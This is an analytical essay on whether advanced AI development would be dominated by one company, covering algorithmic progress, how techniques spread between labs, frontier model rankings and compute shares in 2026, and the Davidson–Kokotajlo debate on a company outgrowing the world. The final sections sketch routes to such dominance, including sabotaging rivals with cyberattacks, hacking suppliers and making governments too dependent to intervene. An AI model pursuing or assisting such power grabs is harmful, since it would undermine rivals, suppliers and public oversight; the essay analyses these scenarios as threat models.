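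The shared curve is roughly lognormal, so the logarithm of a paper's citations follows a bell curve. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) uses 1.3 as a typical variance for that logarithm. As Hanson says, no single paper comes close to dominating a large field. But with that variance, the top 1% of papers would still receive about 12% of all citations, the top 10% about 44%, and the bottom half about 13%.

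Citations may not measure how much of a field's progress comes from a few large discoveries. If researchers cite papers mainly according to how they rank within a field, citations will be distributed in much the same way in every field, even one where a single discovery produced nearly all the progress. Hanson himself allowed that lumpiness might vary "in some more fundamental sense". The more uniform the distribution is across fields, the less evidence it provides about whether AI is an exception.

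In a more direct test, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out which inventions made language models more efficient to train. They removed or replaced one component of a small model at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested improved efficiency 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold.

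They then trained models of different sizes and compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, their figures account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, or 11.7 doublings:

- **The switch from LSTMs to transformers:** 8.5 doublings.
- **A better balance between model size and training data:** 1.9 doublings.
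- **Everything else they counted:** 1.4 doublings.

This progress is very lumpy, with one invention providing 72% of the doublings and two providing 88%. The result relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. It also leaves out improvements in data and everything since 2023. It is still better evidence about AI than citation counts are, and it weakens Hanson's argument.

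These large advances don't show that AI progress was local. Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published a better balance between model size and training data in 2022, so everyone could use both. The transformer, the largest advance, became more useful as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold with the compute of 2017 and 352-fold with that of 2023. This favoured companies with large budgets.

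AI can also be lumpy in how many tasks one system does. Hanson's 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* discussed Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics replied that unified systems would work better. Rohin Shah, for instance, argued that in deep learning a system trained on a whole task tends to beat one assembled from parts. Hanson compared the critics to Marx and Engels, who expected each industry to end up with one monopolist. He pointed out that firms usually grow only where a task needs close coordination or is hard to write a contract for.

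A single leading model can now translate, write programs and interpret images, which fits the critics' view of AI design better than Hanson's. Hanson has so far been more accurate about the industry, because several companies sell such models.

### How techniques travel between companies

Publication is the simplest way gains spread. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, used the transformer, which Google had published a year earlier. Leading companies have since become more secretive. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, design and training method out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition as one reason. But companies still have to advertise, and when one announces that its model can do something new, every rival learns that it is possible, and often roughly how to do it.

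People who change jobs take knowledge with them that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, and several founded companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, so companies there can do little to keep this knowledge from reaching competitors beyond paying people well and protecting particular trade secrets. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that if the winners split up, they are more likely to leave a family of successors than a single ruler, and the AI industry has somewhat followed this pattern.

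A rival can also train its model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500. The team then used the examples to train Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, to follow instructions. Distillation is cheap and fast, but it works only on models that the rival can query. It is also better at helping a rival approach the leader's performance than at helping it surpass the leader. Companies try to prevent distillation by banning it in their terms of service, watching for suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning.

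When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can immediately run the model, adapt it and use it to produce training data. They don't necessarily learn how to make the next one, because the developer may keep the data and training code private. Open weights therefore give followers a better starting point, but a leader that keeps its best model closed stays ahead of that point.

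Selling access lets others use a model without giving them the model itself. A drug company, for example, can rent a leading model to speed up its research. The sale also pays for the seller's next data centre, so it spreads output more than the ability to develop AI. A company that followed the UberTool plan would not sell access, which would deprive its rivals of the model's answers to train on.

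Shared suppliers also spread gains among AI companies. Nvidia can sell a faster chip to every developer, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, manufactures chips for Nvidia and several of its competitors. As an AI company grows, it pays these suppliers more, and they use the income to develop better products for all their customers. But when chips are scarce, suppliers have to choose which customers to serve, and the richest company can order years ahead.

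How much all this helps a follower depends on how much of the leader's advantage is knowledge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that advances at the frontier come mainly from more training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. The compute needed to reach more modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier with relatively little compute, but reaching this year's takes a great many chips, which it can't get from papers or former employees. The paper also finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is specific to particular developers, so techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume.

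*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such private gains would make models with small budgets catch up more slowly, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress. In a two-year takeoff, they may not catch up in time.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are the best-documented case of a leader quickly losing an advantage. OpenAI had the first successful one, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched it within months.

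| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek shows a preview, R1-Lite | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, o1's successor | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with its weights and a paper | 130 |

OpenAI disclosed the general idea on the first day. It had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and results improved both with more of this training and with more time to think. It didn't publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

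DeepSeek's paper describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a large model it had already trained. It gave the model problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had it write a group of solutions to each. Training then made solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The model learned to write longer solutions and to go back over its steps. This first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

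To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added some readable worked examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than one problem out of thirty.

People disagree about how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek said it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages in V3's training data included some text by OpenAI's models. This was in a later version of its paper, which *Nature* published that September. R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used only problems and a check on the answers, is evidence that a company with a good base model didn't need a large supply of o1's reasoning. A second case is Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced on the same day as R1, with similar methods and similar results in mathematics.

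After that the technique spread even faster. DeepSeek used about 800,000 outputs from R1 and V3 to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced a miniature version of the R1-Zero method on a number puzzle for about $30.

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. OpenAI's lead may have begun earlier. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project named Q*, which could solve some mathematical problems, and later reports connected it to o1. If those reports were right, OpenAI had the beginnings of the idea at least 14 months before R1. Secrecy worked fairly well until OpenAI released a product. R1 reached the level of o1 but not of o3, for which OpenAI had reported a score of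 96.7% on the AIME a month before R1 appeared.

The case is strong evidence that a well-equipped follower can copy a valuable method quickly, but weaker evidence that followers with fewer resources can. DeepSeek already had skilled researchers, thousands of chips and a base model whose final training run had cost about $5.6 million by the company's own estimate. A firm without these could download R1 but couldn't have developed it.

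### An illustration of catching up

A simple model shows how copying and growth work against each other. Let G be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Without copying, the leader would grow faster by d a year. Copying closes the gap at a rate c, so

dG/dt = d − cG

The gap stops changing when G = d/c, and the leader is then exp(d/c) times as capable as the follower. With an illustrative value of c = 1 and no further progress by the leader, copying would close about 63% of the logarithmic gap in a year.

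| Leader's growth edge, d | Catch-up rate, c | Ratio at which the gap settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 148 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.65 |

If AI makes the leader's edge ten times as large and copying doesn't speed up, the ratio rises from 1.65 to 148, but it stays at 1.65 if copying also becomes ten times as fast.

Secrecy can eventually have the same effect as speed, but it takes much longer. A leader who keeps an edge of 0.5 but cuts c from 1 to 0.1 also ends up 148 times ahead. If both start 1.65 times ahead, the leader with the tenfold edge is 28 times ahead after one year, while the secretive one is only 5.3 times ahead after three.

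Some channels would probably speed up along with research. A rival with good AI researchers could read papers, guess at hidden methods and test its guesses far faster than people can, and it could collect answers from a leader's AI as fast as the leader sold them. Other channels would still be limited by the weeks or months people take to change jobs and the years suppliers take to build chip factories. The leader also chooses whether to sell access and publish, and it has more reason to stop as its edge grows. So c would most likely rise by less than d, which puts the outcome somewhere between the second and fourth rows of the table.

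*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 study of how long a government could slow its AI companies without falling behind a rival, makes a similar assumption about copying. It assumes that the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by copying. The copying stops if the follower gets ahead, because there is nothing left to copy. Leaks can therefore bring a follower close to the leader, but it needs its own research to overtake.

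The simple model treats d as fixed, but if more capable projects have higher proportional growth rates, the leader's edge increases with the gap. While the gap is small, the extra edge is roughly b × g × G, where b is the earlier measure of this effect and g is the growth rate the two projects share. Copying can then limit the gap only if c is greater than b × g.

Davidson and Houlden's median figures for AI software give a b of about 0.05. Software that doubles every three months has a g of about 2.8 a year, so b × g is 0.14, and a catch-up rate of 1 is easily enough to keep the gap from widening. If research became eight times as fast, which is their median guess, b × g would rise to 1.1. The gap would then slowly widen by itself, but rivals could stop it by copying twice as fast.

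## How concentrated frontier AI is in 2026

No company is far ahead at the frontier of AI in late 2026, and the leader depends on the measure. Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model, OpenAI probably uses the most computing power, and Google owns the most.

### The best model

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, according to the firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, calculated from its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

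First place changed hands several times during the year. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared it, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then released stronger models. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 66 points (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026), and two days later GPT-6 Astra scored five points lower (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic had retaken first place with Claude Fable 5.2.

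First place went from Anthropic to Google and back in under three weeks. But when Google took the lead, Carbon was open only to selected users, so Anthropic still ranked first among public models that day.

Google's year also shows how fast a company can fall behind and recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in April, but by the end of September it scored 30 on the index, and Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 41. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That single release closed a twelve-point gap that had opened within about five months.

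A lead in index points is easier to interpret as the time a rival would need to close it. Google gained about 11 points in the seven weeks between Argon and Neon. At that rate, it would cover the four points between Neon and Fable 5.2 in under three weeks. Releases close together probably exaggerate the pace, because companies work on models for months before releasing them, but a lead of this size is more likely to be weeks or a few months than a year.

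### Tests, effort and price

Small gaps like these depend heavily on the choice of tests. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 61 on 3 September, 53 on 30 September and 57 on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced some of the tests in early September because models were getting too good at the old ones, and it replaced more in October. The October change also changed the companies' ranking. Argon and GPT-6 Astra were level at the end of September, but Argon was seven points behind on the October version.

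No model leads on every test. On the nine tests in the October version, Anthropic came first in four, OpenAI in two, and Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot in one each. Weighting the tests differently could have changed the overall winner.

The effort setting affects a model's score more than the choice of tests does. Developers let users decide how much a model thinks before answering, and Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is several times the gap between the top three companies' scores.

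Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting, while Neon cost $6.44 and scored four points less, so a ranking at equal cost would look different. According to Artificial Analysis, on 17 November OpenAI had most of the models that no competitor could beat on both score and cost, and Anthropic and Meta had the rest. Cost is relevant to whether takeoff is local because a company with a fixed number of chips can run more copies of a cheaper model. However, the index records what customers pay, and a developer's own cost could be much lower.

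### Two proofs on one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The two releases suggest a close race without relying on an index, whose design could make companies look closer than they are.

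It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which makes shortcuts possible. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 grid with roughly ten thousand multiplications. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies also published versions of the proofs for the proof checker Lean.

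The second company's release came less than a day after the first's. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, and people considered that fast. Two companies probably wouldn't both settle a problem this old in the same season if one were years ahead at mathematics.

But a proof's release date may not show when it was found, because OpenAI or Anthropic may have had it for weeks and published it on hearing that the other was ready. A proof is also pass or fail, so a system that found it in an afternoon would end up with the same result as one that needed a month and a hundred times the computing power. People remember ties like this one because they are striking, so to judge the gap in mathematics fairly, an observer would also have to count the problems that only one of the two companies has solved.

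The case also covers only two companies. Days like 23 November would be common in a takeoff where Anthropic and OpenAI stayed level with each other but left everyone else behind.

### Open-weight models

The best open-weight model is a rough measure of how much capability anyone with enough hardware can get without trade secrets of their own. In October, the best models with downloadable weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32 on the index. That was 26 points behind the leader and four behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

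The gap was only 3 points on the previous version of the index, counting models whose developers had promised to release the weights. It grew to 12 because the tests changed. Three-fifths of the new version uses questions or answers that developers can't see, and Artificial Analysis added harder tests of science and coding. The gap may have grown because open-weight developers had tuned their models to public tests, or because the old tests were too easy to separate the best models from the rest.

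The gap also varies by type of task. On scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi 34% and the best downloadable model 13%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work in a computer terminal, Kimi scored highest, at 67%.

Comparing open-weight models with Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a rough estimate of how far they trail the frontier in time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in about February 2026, shared first place in April, and scored 30 on the September version of the index. The best open-weight models scored 32 on the October version. If the two versions were comparable, open-weight models would have been about eight months behind the frontier. The versions aren't fully comparable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse once the tests got harder, so the true lag could easily be several months longer or shorter.

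### Revenue

Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put Anthropic and OpenAI together at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's May figure is about 45% of that total, and the company had just added $15 billion in about two months, so its share by July was probably above half.

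The companies count sales differently, though. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, and since April it has received no share, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, has estimated that its own method would have reduced Anthropic's $30 billion by $8 billion. The same proportional cut would reduce Anthropic's 45% to about 38%.

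Neither figure is a share of the whole market. Google earns money from its models partly through search and other products, and doesn't report that revenue separately.

### Who uses the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in Nvidia H100 equivalents, with other chips converted by their rated speed.

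| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

OpenAI's central estimate is 1.1 times Google DeepMind's. The ranges overlap so much that either company could have been first.

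OpenAI's figure is among the better ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales, and got a similar answer (1.64 million) from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. This estimate might be biased because it came from a competitor. It also implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, though Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud services. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have expanded late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon and Google designed themselves. For DeepMind, Epoch had to guess how Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other products.

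Research compute matters most for recursive self-improvement. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its total compute for research and training, equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100s. Epoch thinks DeepMind used about a million, and Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, which would come to at least 600,000. So the companies were probably about as close in research compute as in total compute, and DeepMind may have had the most.

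All five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI alone at 10% to 15%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips companies had bought were running yet. The remaining chips recommend posts and advertisements, generate video and run open-weight models, among other jobs.

These estimates are now nearly a year old. In testimony, OpenAI's president put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times the previous year's. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect the two companies to end 2026 with about equal power capacity, at five to six gigawatts each.

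### Who owns it

Chip ownership is more concentrated than use. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft was second with just under 3.5 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. Anthropic rents from Google, and in May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX's own AI lab had been using. A smaller deal for Google to use SpaceX chips began in October.

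Such deals let the companies with the best models get compute quickly without building it themselves. They also mean that Google's 25% overstates the compute available to its own lab. About half of Google's AI chips serve its cloud business, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind gets 46% of Google's running chips, with a range from 32% to 67%.

### Compute and algorithms

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If he is right, shares of compute don't settle how concentrated frontier AI is. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed within 10²⁶ training operations, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. backslashN passed on a clarification that the limit includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter thought that the Fable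 and Mythos models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have exceeded that limit.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for Anthropic's fleet, which has as much compute as 1.19 million H100s. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Running at a third of that speed, the whole fleet would have finished the run in about a day and a half. A company with 30,000 H100s, about 2.5% as much compute, would have needed two months.

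Many more companies therefore have the chips to train such a model than have managed to do it. The others presumably lack knowledge, data, or the compute to find out what works. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs, and other labs appear to follow the same pattern. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could therefore need an enormous number of chips to discover a method that takes only a small number to use.

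Other estimates agree that algorithms are important. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they account for 60% to 80% of overall progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress in the best open-weight models therefore came from post-training or from letting the models think for longer. Ivanov isn't sure that the same is true of closed models.

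*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute. It covered many developers, while Kaplan used internal data to describe one company's recent models. Both could be right if the relative importance of compute has changed since reasoning models arrived.

If Kaplan is right, takeoff could become either more or less local. Cheap training runs make it easier for rivals to catch up once they know the method. But methods are easier to hide than data centres, so a company could get far ahead without any visible change in its share of the world's chips.

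### Changes since 2023

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 it grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock of AI chips tripled, so OpenAI's share of the total rose by about half. Comparable estimates for the other developers go back only to the end of 2024.

| Measure | Earlier | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest owners' share of world AI compute | 63% (early 2024) | 71% | Up |
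| Anthropic's share of compute used by the five developers | 14% (end of 2024) | 19% | Up |
| SpaceXAI's share of compute used by the five developers | 14% (end of 2024) | 10% | Down |
| OpenAI's compute compared with Anthropic's | 1.85 times (end of 2024) | 1.46 times | Down |
| Largest user's compute compared with the second's | 1.09 times (end of 2024) | 1.10 times | Flat |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI. The flat ratio in the last row is weak evidence because Epoch's central estimate, which makes DeepMind the largest user in 2024, rests on what Epoch calls "a fairly unprincipled guess" about Google's chips.

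The leader's margin in capability has shrunk. GPT-4 had no close rival for most of a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, while in the autumn of 2026 three companies scored within about four points of one another. The gap between open-weight models and the leaders can't be tracked reliably over time, because changes to the tests can shift the measured gap more than a year of progress might.

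According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, with the change in about April 2024. A six-month lead therefore amounts to nearly twice as many points as it did in 2023, so companies that trail the leader by fewer months than before may not be much closer to it in capability.

### Models that outsiders can't see

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep private or offer to only a few customers. When Claude Opus 4.7 shared first place in April 2026, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Opus 4.7 was 1 point above the trend line for the company's earlier models, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so the 4.8-point difference was equal to about four months of progress. Anthropic may have had a lead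 of that size while the public ranking showed a three-way tie, unless Google and OpenAI also had better models they hadn't released.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently revealed a little more. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Those figures would still not show a lead that came from reinforcement learning.

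For now, a hidden lead probably grows slowly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and experiments still need compute. A company with that advantage over a rival would extend its lead by about two months each year.

During a takeoff the advantage could be much larger, and today's shares would be a poor guide to it. In a simple example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples. The change in their combined share would look unremarkable in the first year, but the share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. Neither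 company would necessarily have gained on the other.

How close the leading AI companies are now also depends on companies continuing to supply their rivals. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, Google rents chips to Anthropic, and *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most people at DeepMind use Anthropic's models through a compute deal. If one of these companies kept its chips or models for its own research, its rivals could lose access to them as soon as their contracts allowed.

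## Whether one company could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson thinks one company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, but he finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". At the end of Forethought's 2025 essay about countries, he explained how it could happen. A company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then have to own more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines, factories and power stations, before a rival caught up.

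The monopoly would begin when one company automated AI research before its competitors and rapidly improved its algorithms. To make the lead last, it could buy most of the world's AI chips, outbidding rivals because its algorithms would do more with each chip and because impressive demonstrations would bring in investors. It could also lobby for favourable regulation, or even sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Davidson imagines the monopoly lasting months or years, while the company fights antitrust cases and tries to make the government too dependent on its services to intervene.

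The company would end up controlling nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because AI would do far more of it than people. But producing things also takes physical capital, and Davidson estimates that everyone else has about $400 trillion of it, four times the world's yearly output. Buying $1 trillion of capital a year wouldn't be enough for the company to overtake them. It would need capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build more robots and robot factories.

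### Nine months of doubling

Davidson supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and still has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. Passing $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the doubling time has to be no longer than the remaining lead divided by 8.6. A company with six months left would have to double its capital every three weeks, and one with two months left would have to double it every week.

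In the original essay, Davidson thought growth this fast was unlikely. He expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrived. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, about 0.4% of the world's total, and would take 8.6 years to pass $400 trillion. If everyone else's capital doubled every two years in the meantime, the company would take 17 years to overtake them.

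A reader pointed out that the doubling time might shrink as the company learned to build better machines. In the last column of the table, the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of capital.

| Doubling time at the start | Time to pass $400 trillion, steady growth | Time to pass $400 trillion, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 2.4 months | 21 months | 9 months |
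| 1 year | 8.6 years | 3.7 years |

If its growth accelerated, a company could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still outgrow the world within nine months. But by the end its capital would be doubling about every ten days, so in ten days it would have to build as many mines, power stations and factories as it had built in its entire history.

Another reader doubted that the company would need as much as half of the world's capital if it had most of the skilled labour. That is probably right, but it makes little difference. If the company's machines produced twice as much per dollar as everyone else's, $200 trillion would be enough, and the company would need only one fewer doubling of its capital.

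### The first trillion dollars

The AI industry's yearly capital spending is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). At that pace, Amazon would need four and a half years to invest $1 trillion, and the four companies together would need sixteen months.

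OpenAI and Anthropic spend much less. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, a twentieth of the sum. The company rents most of its chips, so the money mostly pays for capital that other companies own.

Halving a company's starting capital adds only one doubling to the number it needs. Starting from $220 billion, a company would need 10.8 doublings instead of 8.6. The extra doublings would take about two months if its capital doubles monthly and about two years if it doubles yearly.

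What the money buys matters more. Technology companies are mostly building data centres, which can't make steel or assemble robots. A company that wanted its capital to reproduce itself would need to own mines, chip factories and machine tools in roughly the right proportions. Otherwise it would have to keep buying their products from other people, who would grow richer too.

### How fast industry could copy itself

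Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. If the economy reinvested all of its output and used the production methods of 2017, it would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If it reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

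These figures agree well with Davidson's original guess. Binder considers them conservative, because a robot economy would soon find better methods than those designed for human workers. But they apply to an economy that already has its robots. He thinks that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again.

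Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical growth will lag behind software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design. In the first stage, AI would mostly direct human workers, and fully autonomous factories would come later.

A company that got far ahead in software could therefore spend its whole lead preparing to grow. To outgrow the world, it would need either to keep its monopoly for years or to have its AI discover a production method much faster than any in Binder's tables.

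### Davidson's second thoughts

Soon after publishing the essay, Davidson added a note saying that the company's chances were better than he had thought. He had assumed that people get better at building machines mainly by building more of them. Under that assumption, if the rest of the world reached AGI while it still had more capital than the company, it would build more machines in the next doubling, learn more from them and grow faster from then on, so the company could never catch up.

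A reader asked why the calculation should use the doubling time just after AGI. Davidson agreed that much smarter AI might learn far more from each machine it builds. He now starts the calculation at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when software progress has slowed and a rival could soon match the company's AI. The company needs fast-doubling robots only by then, which gives it more time to experiment with them and much better AI to design them.

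Davidson bet against the company, but suggested that its most plausible route to success involves a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. Whether this is enough depends almost entirely on how much the doubling speeds up. With steady monthly doubling, the company would have $16 trillion after six months, about 4% of the world's capital. With the acceleration in the table above, it would pass $400 trillion in about four months, when its capital would be doubling in less than three days.

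The edit makes the argument more consistent but harder to check. Binder could estimate how fast today's machines might copy themselves because the government records what goes into them, but nobody has comparable data on machines designed by a future AI.

### Kokotajlo's case

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a company could outgrow the world by trading with it. In replies to Davidson's essay, he imagined a company selling drugs, films, games, software and advice produced by its AI. The company would spend the money on raw materials and labour to build a robot economy that doubles quickly. Once this economy was larger than everyone else's, the company would hardly need money.

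The company would also keep its best AI and industrial technology in house and sell the second best, which might still be far better than anything a rival could offer. Its suppliers and customers could become very rich without being able to buy the means to compete with it.

Davidson replied that the company would need help from firms with a lot of bargaining power. His example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, and if the leader refused, it could wait six months and work with the runner-up. If suppliers like ASML kept half of what the new industry earned, the leader could get at most the other half, however fast it grew.

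Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to sell to the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such firms keep secrets on computers with no internet connection and in people's heads. Going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals and keep them from building comparable AI for years, which would leave ASML with no other AI developer to wait for.

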